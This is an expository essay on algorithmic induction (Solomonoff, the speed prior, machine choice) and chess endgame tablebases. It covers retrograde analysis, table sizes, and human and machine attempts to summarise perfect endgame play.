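For classical physics, this penalty is small. Simulating $10^{25}$ molecules with $10^{15}$ time steps per second takes $10^{40}$ steps for every second of cooling, but the penalty is only about 133 bits. Even the $10^{120}$ operations in Lloyd's estimate for the whole universe would add only about 400 bits. The physics program was already more than 14,000 bits behind the cooling law, so the penalty hardly changes the comparison.

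For quantum systems, however, the known general simulation methods take an ordinary computer exponentially more time as the number of particles grows. The penalty therefore grows in proportion to that number, and for a cup of water it would be about as bad as listing the molecules.

Filan and colleagues find that their prior predicts well when the data are easy to compute. If a program can produce the first $n$ bits in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, the number of errors grows at most in proportion to $\log n$. Solomonoff induction makes only finitely many errors on such data. Filan and colleagues' weights are computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but no program can compute them in polynomial time. The proof of this last result resembles Putnam's.

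Under Solomonoff's weighting, two programs that always print the same output keep the same relative weight forever. But under the speed prior, the penalty shrinks one program's share towards zero if it takes longer and longer compared with the other. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* concludes that a program much slower than a known fast one is very unlikely to have produced the data.

That conclusion depends on why one adopts the penalty. An observer with little time has an obvious reason to avoid slow programs. An observer with unlimited computing power would have a reason only if it believed that the universe itself runs on a machine with limited resources, as Schmidhuber assumes. From this assumption he predicts that apparent randomness comes from a fast hidden generator, that the universe probably won't last many times longer than it has so far, and that large quantum computers "will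 not work well".

Hutter treats speed as irrelevant to whether a theory is true. Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electric charge, is "computationally a nightmare", but this doesn't count against it as an account of electricity, magnetism and chemistry. His view seems right unless there is independent evidence that the universe has limited computing power. If there is no such limit, penalizing slow theories could lead an observer with unlimited computing power to reject the true laws just because they are slow to simulate.

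### Which machine?

Program lengths depend on the machine. After ten zeros, most people expect another zero, and in an ordinary programming language "print zeros forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones". *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* points out that the second program is shorter on some odd universal machines. Somebody could also design a machine with the laws of physics built in as a single short instruction. The physics program would then be little longer than its 800-bit address. If it predicted every error, it could compete with the cooling law after a few hundred readings.

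One universal machine can imitate another by running an interpreter, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program for any output by at most the length of the interpreter. If each machine's interpreter for the other is 1,000 bits long, switching between them changes the gap between two hypotheses by at most 2,000 bits, and the cooling law would keep its lead over both the printed log and the physics program. But the interpreter can be any length, and Sterkenburg notes that two machines chosen after seeing a sequence can assign it probabilities that differ by any ratio. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a related result by Leike and Hutter that for any environment and any way of acting in it, there is a machine on which that way of acting counts as optimal.

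*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls the problem a "philosophical nuisance" and proposes using only natural machines, meaning those with a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. It admits that choosing the reference machine in this way is circular.

The other standard reply is that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate, because different machines' forecasts converge. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* objects that computable approximations to the method don't always converge. A logically omniscient observer can avoid this objection by using the exact method. But convergence doesn't help with the thermometer log, because the macrovariable has an advantage only when there is too little data for the forecasts to have converged.

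The result therefore holds for ordinary machines but not for every conceivable one. This limitation is less serious than it sounds, because an observer whose machine has physics built in has in effect started out knowing the laws, and so is already partway to being Laplace's demon.

### Short programs and true ones

People often take the error bound as support for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the guarantee. The method learns every computable pattern because it gives every computable hypothesis positive weight. If the true hypothesis starts with weight $w$, the bound is $-\ln w$, whether or not the weights favour short programs. The guarantee also assumes that the data come from a computable source, and Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who says that nature is not, as far as he knows, "hampered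 by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

Hutter argues that simpler theories are more likely to be true. He assumes that every computable universe exists and that ours comes from a program picked at random from all those of up to $L$ bits. A program of length $\ell$ can have any useless bits added to its end, so it appears in about $2^{L-\ell}$ versions. Shorter programs have more versions, so we most likely live in the simplest universe that fits our observations. The counting is roughly valid, but the argument makes a large assumption about what exists and how we came to be where we are.

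A hypothesis can predict well without being exactly true, as the thermometer log shows. The cooling law is only approximately true and leaves out the molecules. It gets the most weight because it predicts the readings in few bits, which is no evidence that the water lacks molecules. That weight is enough to answer whether an observer needs macrovariables to predict accurately, but not to show that temperature is a fundamental part of the world.

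Sterkenburg's point weakens one part of the bit count. An observer could give the physics program a weight of one half from the start and still learn every computable pattern. It would then favour physics over the cooling law after 1,000 readings, so the cooling law's higher weight depends on a preference for short programs. The case against listing molecules doesn't depend on that preference, because there are at least $2^{6 \times 10^{25}}$ possible lists and, whatever weights an observer chooses, no more than a thousand of them can each have more than a thousandth of the total. The observer can't use an 8,000-bit log to narrow them down to one unless it had some reason, such as a simple beginning of the universe, to single out that list in advance.

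## Chess endgame tablebases: how perfect play is computed and stored

Both players in a chess endgame see the whole board and know all the rules, so they have nothing to measure and no laws to infer from data. If they can't tell who will win with best play, they lack only the computation needed to work it out.

*Strongly solved Ostle*, a paper about a small board game, calls a game *strongly solved* when the result of best play is known from every legal position. Nobody has strongly solved chess, but tablebases give this result for every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings, except the rare ones where castling is still possible.

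### Working backwards from checkmate

A player who thinks ahead has to follow a number of lines that multiplies with every move. Many of these lines run into the same positions, though, and for a few pieces a computer can list all the positions. *Retrograde analysis* starts from the positions where the game is over and works backwards. ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play* (2015) describes the marking procedure. If White is the side trying to win, the program works like this:

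1. List every legal position with the given pieces, with either side to move.
2. Mark with 0 every position in which Black is in checkmate.
3. Mark with 1 every position in which White has a move to a position marked 0.
4. Mark with 2 every unmarked position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to marked positions.
5. Mark with 3 every unmarked position in which White has a move to a position marked 2, and carry on, alternating sides, until nothing changes.
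6. Call the remaining positions draws. (If Black could also win, first repeat the process with the colours swapped.)

The marks count half-moves, meaning a move by one player. If $p'$ is a position that one legal move from $p$ leads to, the mark $d(p)$ satisfies

$$d(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if Black is in checkmate} \\ 1 + \min d(p') & \text{if White is to move} \\ 1 + \max d(p') & \text{if Black is to move,} \end{cases}$$

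where a draw counts as infinity. White hurries towards mate and Black delays it. Stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move but isn't in check, needs its own rule. Otherwise the program would find that "all" of Black's zero moves lose.

King and rook against king is a small example. Chess players name each square by its column (a to h) and row (1 to 8). In the following chain of positions, the white king stays on e6.

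| Mark | To move | White rook | Black king | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Black | c8 | e8 | Checkmate |
| 1 | White | c1 | e8 | Rook to c8 gives mate |
| 2 | Black | c1 | d8 | The only legal move is to e8 |
| 3 | White | h1 | d8 | Rook to c1 leads to the position marked 2 |
| 4 | Black | h1 | e8 | The king must go to d8 or f8, and both moves lead to positions marked 3 |

In the first position, the rook attacks all of row 8 and the white king guards the three squares in front of the black king. White's last move must have brought the rook up the c column from one of seven squares, so the program marks the seven corresponding positions with a 1.

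Before that, the black king could have come from d8 or f8. From f8 it could also have gone to g7 or g8, so the program leaves that position unmarked for now. From d8 it had no other legal move if the rook was anywhere from c1 to c6, so the program marks those six positions with a 2. It doesn't mark the position with the rook on c7, because the king could have taken the rook, and two bare kings are a draw.

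*Chess Endgame Database for White King and Rook against Black King (KRK)* (Bain and van Hoff, 1994) lists all 28,056 positions of this ending with Black to move, counting rotations and reflections of a position only once. Black is already checkmated in 27 positions. White mates after one move by Black in 78 positions and after two in 246. The most common distance to mate is fourteen moves, with 4,553 positions, and the longest is sixteen, with 390. Another 2,796 positions are draws, nearly all because Black can take the rook.

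The unmarked positions are draws. If it is Black's turn in one of them, either Black is in stalemate or some legal move leads to another unmarked position, because otherwise the program would have marked it. If it is White's turn, no move leads to a marked position. Black can therefore stay among the unmarked positions forever.

The equation for $d(p)$ can also be used to check a finished table. If every entry agrees with the entries one move away, the whole table is right, because each finite entry then leads down step by step to a checkmate. Without such a check, a wrong entry caused by a programming error or a damaged disk can go unnoticed. Bain and van Hoff say they can't guarantee their table is correct, although its counts match those of a table from 1977.

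### Choosing a move

Most tables store whether each position is a win, draw or loss, along with a distance, either to mate or to the next winning capture or promotion (*conversion*). Without the distance, a player who looks one move ahead could shuffle a rook back and forth forever, always in a won position but never closer to mate. A third kind of table counts the moves to mate or to the next winning capture or pawn move. It suits tournament play best, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

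In the fourth row of the table above, White has twenty legal moves to look up. Moving the rook to c1 leads to a position listed as one move to mate, and the other nineteen moves lead to positions with higher numbers, so White chooses that rook move.

A chess teacher would explain the same ending using the *opposition*, in which the kings face each other with one square between them and whoever has to move must give way. The kings on e6 and e8 are in opposition. With Black to move and the rook on h1, the black king has to step aside, and White's rook then cuts off its escape. The program finds the same moves by comparing numbers, without ever testing for the opposition.

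The same is true of a *fortress*, a set-up that a side with fewer or weaker pieces can hold forever. ChessBase gives a related example with a queen against a rook. Black draws by checking the white king with the rook from h7, g7 and f7. If the king steps onto the e column, the rook pins the queen and forces an exchange, and if the king goes to h6 to take the rook, the capture leaves Black in stalemate. The table leaves this position unmarked, and a program with the table picks the rook check on h7 because it leads to another unmarked position.

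The player does use summaries in a wider sense, however. The number fourteen stands for 4,553 positions, and the player acts on it instead of studying the board. But anyone who has the rules and the aim of mating quickly can define this summary without knowing anything else about chess.

The position is also a summary, because many different games can reach the same one. Kryukov notes in *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames* that the complete state of a game would include the earlier positions, which matter for the repetition rule, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. A table can safely leave out the earlier positions, because a perfect winning line never repeats one and a repetition in a drawn line doesn't change the result. Like a causal state, the position merges histories that lead to the same future. Leaving out the move count is riskier,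 because a table of distances to mate that ignores the fifty-move rule may list a win where the opponent can claim a draw.

Lichess sorts its online eight-piece tables into 575 folders by material, each with separate files for 1,806 arrangements of the kings. To look up a position, the server turns it into an index number, finds the right compressed block and unpacks just enough to read the entry. Each file gives distances for one side's wins only, so the server first predicts which side is winning by looking one move ahead and comparing the pieces. This relies on the familiar chess judgement that the side with more material is probably winning. If the prediction is wrong, the server needs a second lookup with the colours swapped, which only delays the answer.

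### Sizes and records

| Pieces | Legal positions | Size in Syzygy format | Longest known win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.6 \times 10^{10}$ | About 1 GB | Mate in 127 moves |
| 6 | $3.8 \times 10^{12}$ | About 160 GB | Mate in 262 moves |
| 7 | $4.2 \times 10^{14}$ | 18.4 TB | Mate in 549 moves |
| 8 | $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ | 1–2 petabytes (estimate) | 584 moves to conversion |

The position counts are Kryukov's and treat mirror images and colour-swapped versions as the same position. The mates in the table come from Haworth (2013), in *Chess Endgame Records*. Syzygy is a compact format by the programmer Ronald de Man that gives the result and the distance to the next capture or pawn move.

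The seven-piece Syzygy tables use only about 0.35 bits per position, according to revoof in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Storing three equally likely results with no pattern would take 1.58 bits per position, even without any distances, so the entries must follow strong patterns. Where a capture is possible, the file may contain whatever value compresses best, and the program reading it has to check the captures to get the true result. An older set of seven-piece tables, which Moscow State University computed on its Lomonosov supercomputer in 2012, gives exact distances to mate and takes up about 140 TB.

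In the 549-move mate, White promotes a pawn to a knight after only six moves, and the real difficulty begins there, with queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who computes endgame tables, makes this point in ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). One can usually lengthen a mate by adding captures or promotions at the start, so Bourzutschky prefers to count moves to conversion. (The figure of 546 moves that some accounts give comes from a 545-move mate with an extra piece for White to capture first.)

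Haworth noticed that the longest mate grows about tenfold with every three pieces added. From this trend, he gave a 90% chance that eight-piece chess would contain a mate of at least 1,000 moves. Bourzutschky has since computed many of the eight-piece endings without pawns and found no win longer than 584 moves. That figure counts moves to conversion rather than to mate, and the tables are incomplete, so a longer mate may still turn up. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) notes that a win this long is only of theoretical interest because it ignores the fifty-move rule.

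Eight-piece tables are harder to make partly because of promotion. The program can't finish the table for an ending until it has the results for every ending that a capture or promotion could lead to. For rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, this means 175 eight-piece endings. Allowing pawns to promote only to queens would reduce this to eight but make some results wrong, because occasionally the only good move is to promote to a knight, bishop or rook.

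The partial tables that Lichess announced in February 2026 get around this by covering only positions with an *opposing pair*, a white pawn and a black pawn that face each other in the same column. Neither pawn can promote until something is captured. Every move without a capture therefore leads to another position in the set, and every capture leads to a seven-piece position that is already solved. An opposing pair can be placed in only 120 ways, compared with 2,256 for any two pawns. The set contains 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that come up in real games. People used a chess concept to choose which positions to compute, although the table's moves don't depend on that concept.

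A complete set of eight-piece tables looks feasible but expensive. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (Nordlandia and syzygy, February 2026), de Man, who posts as syzygy, estimates that a machine with 4 TB of shared memory should be enough to generate them if it uses a method that needs only one bit per position for one side. The finished tables would take up one or two petabytes, which "fits in a room". He expects the full set to exist eventually, but is less sure about nine pieces.

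### Three ways to hold the same knowledge

Perfect play can be stored as the finished table, or as the rules of chess together with the program that does the marking. A third way is to learn rules of thumb, such as using the rook to shut the black king into a smaller and smaller box.

| For all seven-piece endings | Length | Time to get an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished table | 18.4 TB | A fraction of a second | Perfect |
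| Rules and generating program | Perhaps 20 kilobytes | Months | Perfect |
| Rules of thumb | A shelf of books at most | Seconds or minutes | Often wrong |

The 20 kilobytes are a rough guess, but even if the program were ten times longer, it would still be nearly a hundred million times shorter than the table. The program is shorter even for king and rook against king, whose positions with Black to move fill a 519-kilobyte text file in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chess (King-Rook vs. King)* (1994). Since the program produces the table, the table's Kolmogorov complexity can't be much more than the program's length. Computer scientists call an object *logically deep* if every short program that produces it takes a very long time to run. The seven-piece table seems to fit this definition, though nobody has proved that a short, fast program for it is impossible.

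The running time is long because the program has to fill in the whole table together. Bain and van Hoff explain that working out each position separately would take far too much computing. Generating the seven-piece tables took Bojun Guo five months on two machines, one of which had 384 threads and more than a terabyte of memory.

People have used both methods on an ending from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Only one move saved Black, a bishop move into the corner, and it took about thirty years for anyone to show this convincingly. FinalGen, a 2012 program that generates the results for each position from scratch, was the first computer tool that could do it. The opposing-pair tables now give the same answer in a single lookup.

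Rules of thumb are much faster to use than the generating program and much shorter than the table, but they can fail. At the 2001 world championship, Peter Svidler had a queen against Boris Gelfand's rook and could have forced mate in 22 moves. Fifty moves later, Svidler was still 14 moves from mate, and the game was a draw.

Adding pieces makes these differences larger. The program for all 32 pieces would need only a few more instructions than the one for seven, to handle rules such as castling. But the full game has roughly $5 \times 10^{44}$ positions, so even at 0.35 bits each, the table would fill about $10^{30}$ disks of 20 TB.

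### What an omniscient player needs

A logically omniscient player needs only the rules. They determine whether White can force mate after a given move, so the player already knows the answer and doesn't need 18.4 TB of stored results. A player with unbounded computing power doesn't need the table either, because it could run the generating program before every move and delete the results afterwards. Storing the results helps only a player with limited time, so the table is a way to economize, just as rules of thumb are. The table saves time but uses a great deal of storage, while rules of thumb save both but are less accurate.

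A tablebase nevertheless predicts the result of perfect play without error in every position it covers. This doesn't require logical omniscience, or any reasoning at the board. The prediction is also narrow, because it applies only when both sides play perfectly. The table for queen against rook correctly listed Svidler's position as a win, but neither player played perfectly.

The table also leaves out nearly everything else that follows from the rules. For example, it has no entry for whether White can win a certain rook ending without ever moving the king. The rules settle the question, so a logically omniscient player would know the answer, but a program would have to run a new retrograde analysis with the king's moves removed. Similarly, if stalemate became a loss for the player who has no move, many drawn endings with a king and pawn against a king would become wins, but the old table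 would still list them as draws. Someone would have to change one rule in the generating program and run it for a long time again, while a logically omniscient player would know the new results once told of the change.

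## Attempts to summarise perfect endgame play

Rules of thumb are much shorter than a tablebase, but they often fail. Perhaps none could do much better, or perhaps nobody has found the right ones yet. Since about 1980, researchers have used tablebases to test how much of perfect play people and machines can condense.

### Two bishops against a knight

John Roycroft, the editor of the endgame magazine *EG*, made the most determined attempt by one person. He had studied endgames all his life and was a strong player, though not a master. He claimed to have mastered king and rook against king and knight, an ending nobody had fully understood before a computer produced its table. In 1980, Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett tested this claim by having him play won positions against the table, and he made no imperfect moves.

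He then looked for an ending too complex for an unaided person to master, and chose king and two bishops against king and knight. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) reprinted his account of the experiment in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*. The ending has some 250 million positions, and in the longest win the side with the bishops needs 66 moves to capture the knight. Chess players had long thought the ending was a draw, because in 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had described a fortress in which the knight stands diagonally next to a corner square, with its king nearby. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed the table at Roycroft's suggestion, and in 1983 it showed that the bishops win from nearly every position, including the fortress.

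That year, Roycroft divided one of the longest wins into five phases:

| Phase | What happens | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White frees a king or bishop that Black has hemmed in | Up to about 12 |
| 2 | White slowly drives the black king from the centre, and Black sets up the fortress | About 14 |
| 3 | White drives the king out of the fortress for good | About 8 |
| 4 | Black fights for freedom, nearly rebuilds the fortress several times, and ends up at the edge | About 23 |
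| 5 | White wins the knight | About 12 |

Parts of this are precise. In the third phase, for example, White has to reach one of only four known positions in which Black must leave the fortress and can't rebuild it in any corner. But no textbook covered the fourth phase, and Roycroft wrote of its "excruciating slowness and mystery". He could describe what Black was trying to do and where the pieces finished, but White can't use that description to choose a move.

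In October 1984, Roycroft began several months of private study, with very little access to the table. In 1985, he played the bishops from ten won positions against the table's perfect defence. He won eight of them and gave up on the other two after 70 and 69 moves. Perfect play would have taken 38% as many moves as he used.

In the second part of the experiment, Roycroft could consult the table as much as he liked, though it didn't include explanations for the moves. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that he achieved "at least partial mastery" but couldn't master the whole ending.

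### Three possible explanations

Suppose a program may take at most $t$ steps to choose each move. Let $L_{\text{win}}(t)$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program that wins from every won position, and $L_{\text{best}}(t)$ the length of the shortest one that always wins as quickly as possible. A program that always wins as quickly as possible also always wins, so

$$L_{\text{win}}(t) \le L_{\text{best}}(t).$$

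If $t$ is very large, the short program that generates the table is enough. If there is only time for a lookup, the finished table is enough, and Thompson's version for two bishops against a knight takes up about 120 megabytes. A human player needs something in between, short enough to learn and fast enough to use during a game.

There may be no short, fast rule, because every program fast enough to use is too long to learn. Or such a rule may exist but depend on patterns for which people have no concepts. Or winning might be fairly simple and only winning in the fewest moves complicated, in which case $L_{\text{win}}(t)$ would be much smaller than $L_{\text{best}}(t)$. The right explanation could vary between endings, or between phases of the same ending.

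Roycroft won eight of his ten games while using about 2.6 times as many moves as necessary, which suggests that exact play requires detail that winning does not. But someone with a complete rule for winning, however slow, would have won all ten. The two games he abandoned had already lasted longer than the longest perfect win. He may have failed in them because no learnable rule exists, because he lacked the right concepts, or only because he needed another year of practice. Ten games is also a very small sample. Even if it were random, eight wins would be compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

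### Winning slowly

Queen against rook gives clearer evidence that people can learn to win without learning to play perfectly. It has 1.9 million positions, and the longest win takes 31 moves. In ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, top players say that winning with the queen is easy and then fail against Thompson's table. Walter Browne, a grandmaster who won the US championship several times, couldn't win within fifty moves from one of the two positions with the longest wins. Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov failed together in a hurried attempt after a tournament round, and so did Artur Yusupov, one of the best players in the world.

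Peter Leko also failed, at the age of 14. He then worked out a method overnight, in bed in the dark, and the next morning he beat the computer with what ChessBase calls flawless play. This is only an anecdote, but it's hard to explain if no learnable method exists. The endgame writer André Chéron had already set out a winning strategy in seven pages. Browne's and Kasparov's failures therefore show that even one of the world's best players may not know the method.

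Part of the difficulty was the style of the defence. Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, analysed 24 games in which masters played this ending. He also used the table to measure how often common rules of thumb, such as giving check, lead to better moves. He then wrote a program that had access to the perfect table but chose defences likely to cause human mistakes. People made larger errors on average against it than against a standard table-based program. So the defence that lasts longest against perfect play isn't always the hardest for a person to meet, and the table's move count is only a rough guide to human difficulty.

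Even in king and pawn against king, some winning moves are slower than others. A 1998 paper by Haworth and M. Velliste, included with Haworth's *Chess endgame news* (2019), gives an example. With the white king on c4, a white pawn on b2 and the black king on c8, White wins fastest by moving the king to b5. Moving it to b4 or c5 also wins, but takes longer. A rule for perfect play therefore has to exclude two moves that a rule for winning could allow.

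In other positions, only the best move works. With the white king on d1, a white pawn on c3 and the black king on f8, White wins by moving the king to c2 but only draws by moving it to d2. A rule that ignored this difference would give the wrong result rather than just delay the win.

Some of the longest wins seem to require this kind of precision for many moves in a row. ChessBase's author once showed Kasparov and four leading analysts two positions from the middle of a six-piece win lasting more than 200 moves. White needs eight accurate moves to get from one to the other, and any deviation allows a draw. He asked them only which position came first. After a few minutes they laughed and said it was impossible to tell, because the two looked exactly equivalent.

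Over those eight moves, a player needs the detail to win at all, so the difficulty can't come only from demanding the quickest win. Perhaps no short, fast rule exists, or one does and the analysts lacked its concepts. To see progress without a table, a player needs a quantity that is easy to judge and changes steadily as the win gets closer. With a rook against a bare king, the size of the box around the king is nearly such a quantity. Kasparov's team knew of none for their ending, but a few minutes' thought by five people is weak evidence that none exists.

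### Thirteen masters and a queen

Michie and Hayes-Michie turned next to queen against two bishops, an ending they thought even harder for people. Roycroft wrote to thirteen masters and endgame specialists, enclosing a 71-move win with perfect play by both sides. He asked them to describe its main features and, if they wished, to suggest principles or name patterns. His own five phases for the bishops and knight ending served as an example.

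Only three replied, and the published report does not name them. One saw "no special phases" but noticed that the queen often moved suddenly to a distant square. Another counted three phases: White brings out the king in 10 moves, squeezes Black from both sides for 33, and pushes the black pieces towards a corner for 28. This master compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. The third placed the breaks between phases after moves 5, 24 and 60.

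The two masters who found phases gave similar accounts, in which White's king comes out, Black's pieces lose ground and the black king ends up at the edge. But they disagreed about where each phase ended. Their accounts describe a finished game well, but a player who knew them would still have to find each move. According to the most detailed reply, all but one of the queen moves available at move 44 would have let Black reach a known fortress. White could not have identified the right move from either list of phases.

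The writer of that reply recognised all the short manoeuvres in the win, including pins, squeezes and roundabout king moves that leave the opponent to move, but couldn't find any pattern in their order and suspected that there was none. This suggests that there is no short rule, although a master can recognise only familiar patterns. The writer acknowledged this problem, adding that the computer might have used unknown manoeuvres and that perhaps "for just this reason I have failed to perceive them".

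The same master wondered whether the phases people find in such a game are "really there". This is hard to judge because the example in Roycroft's letter prompted readers to look for phases. Asking thirteen people to describe the same game without an example would have better tested whether they divide it in the same places. Three replies about one line of play can't show whether a rule exists for the whole ending.

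Still, the master thought players had learned something simple and useful from the table. As far as the writer could tell, the queen wins unless the bishops reach that fortress or a position leading to it. This summary doesn't provide the 71 moves, but a player who knows it might try to win where they would once have accepted a draw.

### Rules that people can read

An expert may also know a rule without being able to state it. Michie (1990) argues in *Lighthill 17 years on* that trained experts can't introspect on the brain processes behind their skill, so asking them for their rules often fails. This can't fully explain Roycroft's difficulty with two bishops, because he had trouble playing the ending as well as describing it. But it does seem to explain grandmasters' difficulty with another ending, in which White has a pawn on a7, one step from promotion, and Black has a rook. Michie writes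 in *Discovery as Collaboration* that grandmasters can say with almost perfect accuracy whether White is winning, but can't come close to giving complete reasons.

Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, tried to recover the missing reasons from examples. The usual way to build a program that imitated an expert was to interview the expert and write down rules. Shapiro puts the rate of progress at about one finished rule per working day. A technique called *rule induction* instead asks the expert for examples:

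1. The expert describes each example by a fixed list of attributes, such as whether Black can safely give check, and labels it with the right answer.
2. A program builds a decision tree, a series of questions about the attributes that leads to the right answer for every example so far.
3. If the tree gets a new position wrong, the expert adds that position to the examples and the program builds a new tree.

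Earlier programs of this type had produced trees that people couldn't understand. Shapiro therefore had the expert first divide the problem into smaller ones. The program then built a tree for each, and the answer from one tree became an attribute in the tree above it. For the pawn on a7, Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, supplied the examples. This produced nine trees on four levels. Many of them deal with recognisable chess ideas, such as a double attack, a threatened checkmate or a white king in check.

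The nine trees classified the positions with no errors. Shapiro also generated 50 trees without dividing up the problem, and these were completely accurate too. The division came from people, and it made the rules easier to understand but wasn't necessary for accuracy. The undivided trees are a small example of a correct rule that people find opaque, though this ending turned out to also have a readable version that was just as accurate.

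Shapiro notes that when the examples cover every possible case, an induced rule acts as "a compact replacement for the facts". The rule can then make no mistakes and has nothing new to predict. A summary could replace a tablebase in much the same sense, but Shapiro's rules replace only part of one. They determine whether White can win, not which move to play, and they apply only when the pawn is on a7. Evaluating their attributes can also require some calculation, because checking whether a skewer is coming, for example, may involve looking a few moves ahead.

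Shapiro's other test was king and pawn against king with Black to move. A main tree used the answers to five smaller problems, including whether the pawn can simply run to promotion. The induced rules again classified the positions correctly. People writing programs by hand had found even this small ending surprisingly hard. Haworth and Velliste describe how these programmers kept adding rules but still left some positions uncovered. Shapiro's success suggests that at least some of these gaps came from the way people were writing rules, and that a persistent list of exceptions is poor evidence that no complete rule exists.

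Other authors have used tables to write for human players. John Nunn, a British grandmaster and mathematician, published three books between 1992 and 1995 that explain more than twenty endings from Thompson's tables. He expected further explanations in "more human friendly terms". Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko later used a tablebase and machine learning to derive teaching material for mating with a bishop and knight. This work shows that people can extract useful advice from a table, but it doesn't prove that a short rule covers every position, because a reader can learn a lot from a good explanation and still make mistakes.

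### Letting a machine choose the concepts

In Shapiro's experiments, people chose the attributes and the smaller problems. If the endgame of two bishops against a knight requires concepts that nobody has, this method won't supply them. Michie and Hayes-Michie therefore hoped that a program could invent its own concepts from a raw list of positions. They first tried this on the much simpler question of whether a position with a white king, a white rook and a black king is legal when White is to move. There are 262,144 ways to place the three pieces, and about a third are illegal.

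Stephen Muggleton's program CIGOL received only the names of the squares. The first example had the white king on c4, the black king on d5 and the rook on h1, an illegal position because the kings are next to each other. In the second, both kings were one row higher. CIGOL first proposed that any position with the rook on h1 and the kings on those two columns was illegal, and the user rejected this. It then proposed a new relation that linked 4 with 5 and 5 with 6, and the user named it "adjacent".

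CIGOL formed the beginnings of a useful concept without anyone supplying it, but a person had to reject the bad generalisation and recognise the good one. When Michie and Hayes-Michie let the programs accept every proposal automatically, the programs usually adopted some false rules. The concept "adjacent" is also very far from a description of the fourth phase of Roycroft's ending. The experiment shows that a program can add to its list of concepts, but not that it could find the ones Roycroft needed, if there are any.

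A person doesn't have to approve each concept a neural network uses, because training adjusts all the network's internal numbers together. Haworth and Velliste tried early on to train neural networks on the endgame of king and pawn against king. They considered giving the networks only the squares of the three pieces, but also worked out layers of further features, such as the distances between the pieces and whether the kings were in opposition. Such features can speed up learning, but they also make it harder to tell whether the network has learned a concept from the positions or depends on those the researchers supplied.

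In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player. The network started from the board and the rules, and learns from games the program plays against itself. The study covered nine endings with three or four pieces, using every won or drawn position in which at least one legal move would spoil the result. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so slow wins didn't count.

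The researchers tested an early network and a much stronger later one. Each first chose a move directly and then with a search of 400 simulations, in which the program explores possible continuations before deciding. Added up over all nine endings, the results are:

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Later | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

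The test included about 20.7 million positions, so with a short search the later network made a mistake in about one in every 29,000. In queen against rook, it made 4,011 mistakes without search and 46 with it. These programs have become stronger since 2021, so these results reflect an older network's performance rather than the limit of the method.

They show that a fast procedure can preserve the result in almost every position of these small endings without looking anything up in a table, but not that the procedure is short. Networks of this type contain tens of millions of adjustable numbers, more than the number of positions in the test, though the network uses the same numbers to play the rest of chess. The test measured only the moves, so it also doesn't establish that the network has a compact concept for, say, a fortress.

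Preserving a win at each move is also not enough to finish the game, as the player who shuffles a rook forever shows. Haque and colleagues do not determine how often the network would run into the fifty-move rule, so their test provides less information about $L_{\text{win}}(t)$ than the low error rates suggest.

In queen against rook, the network without search tended to make more mistakes at distances from the win that few positions have, not simply in the longest wins. This is perhaps because training taught it common patterns better than rare ones, but the researchers didn't count how often each distance came up in training. Search removed all the mistakes at short distances but left some at long ones. In one position, two king moves win, but both the network and the search at first rated a third king move higher, although it only draws. The program needed about 12,000 simulations to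 choose a winning move. A rule that is almost always right can still leave a few exceptions that take much more computing to resolve.

Networks may also contain patterns that are unfamiliar to people but still learnable. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that were uncommon in human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then studied positions illustrating these concepts, and all four did better on further positions of the same kind.

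This makes it more plausible that people could learn a rule that their current concepts can't express. But the study was about strong play in chess generally, where there is usually no table to show that AlphaZero's move is best. It also showed only that four players improved on selected positions, which is much less than learning a complete method for an ending. To test whether people could learn such a method, researchers could extract concepts from a network trained on two bishops against a knight, teach them to players like Roycroft, and see whether the players then win positions they previously couldn't. Success would show that the players had lacked concepts, but failure would be much weaker evidence that they hadn't, because the concepts might be the wrong ones or the teaching might be poor.

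### A search that would settle part of the question

However many attempts fail, a short, fast rule may still exist. An observer with unbounded computing power could find out by checking every program up to a chosen length and time limit, as in Gödel's search for short proofs.

The observer would test every program of up to 800,000 bits, or 100 kilobytes, which is about the length of a short book. It would start from every won position, let the program choose White's moves with a limit of a million steps per move, and follow every possible reply by Black. It would reject any program that ever runs out of time, makes an illegal move, gives up the win or lets Black continue forever. Each check would end because there are finitely many positions, so a program that depends only on the current position either wins or allows a position to repeat.

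If none of the roughly $2^{800{,}001}$ programs passes, no rule for winning exists within those limits. If one does, the observer can search again, this time for programs that always win in the fewest moves, and compare the lengths of the shortest programs from the two searches. That would show whether exact play requires much more detail than winning.

The search wouldn't show whether people could understand the surviving program. To test that, somebody would first have to decide which concepts count as human and how much explanation a person is allowed, and Leko's experience suggests that the answer can change overnight.

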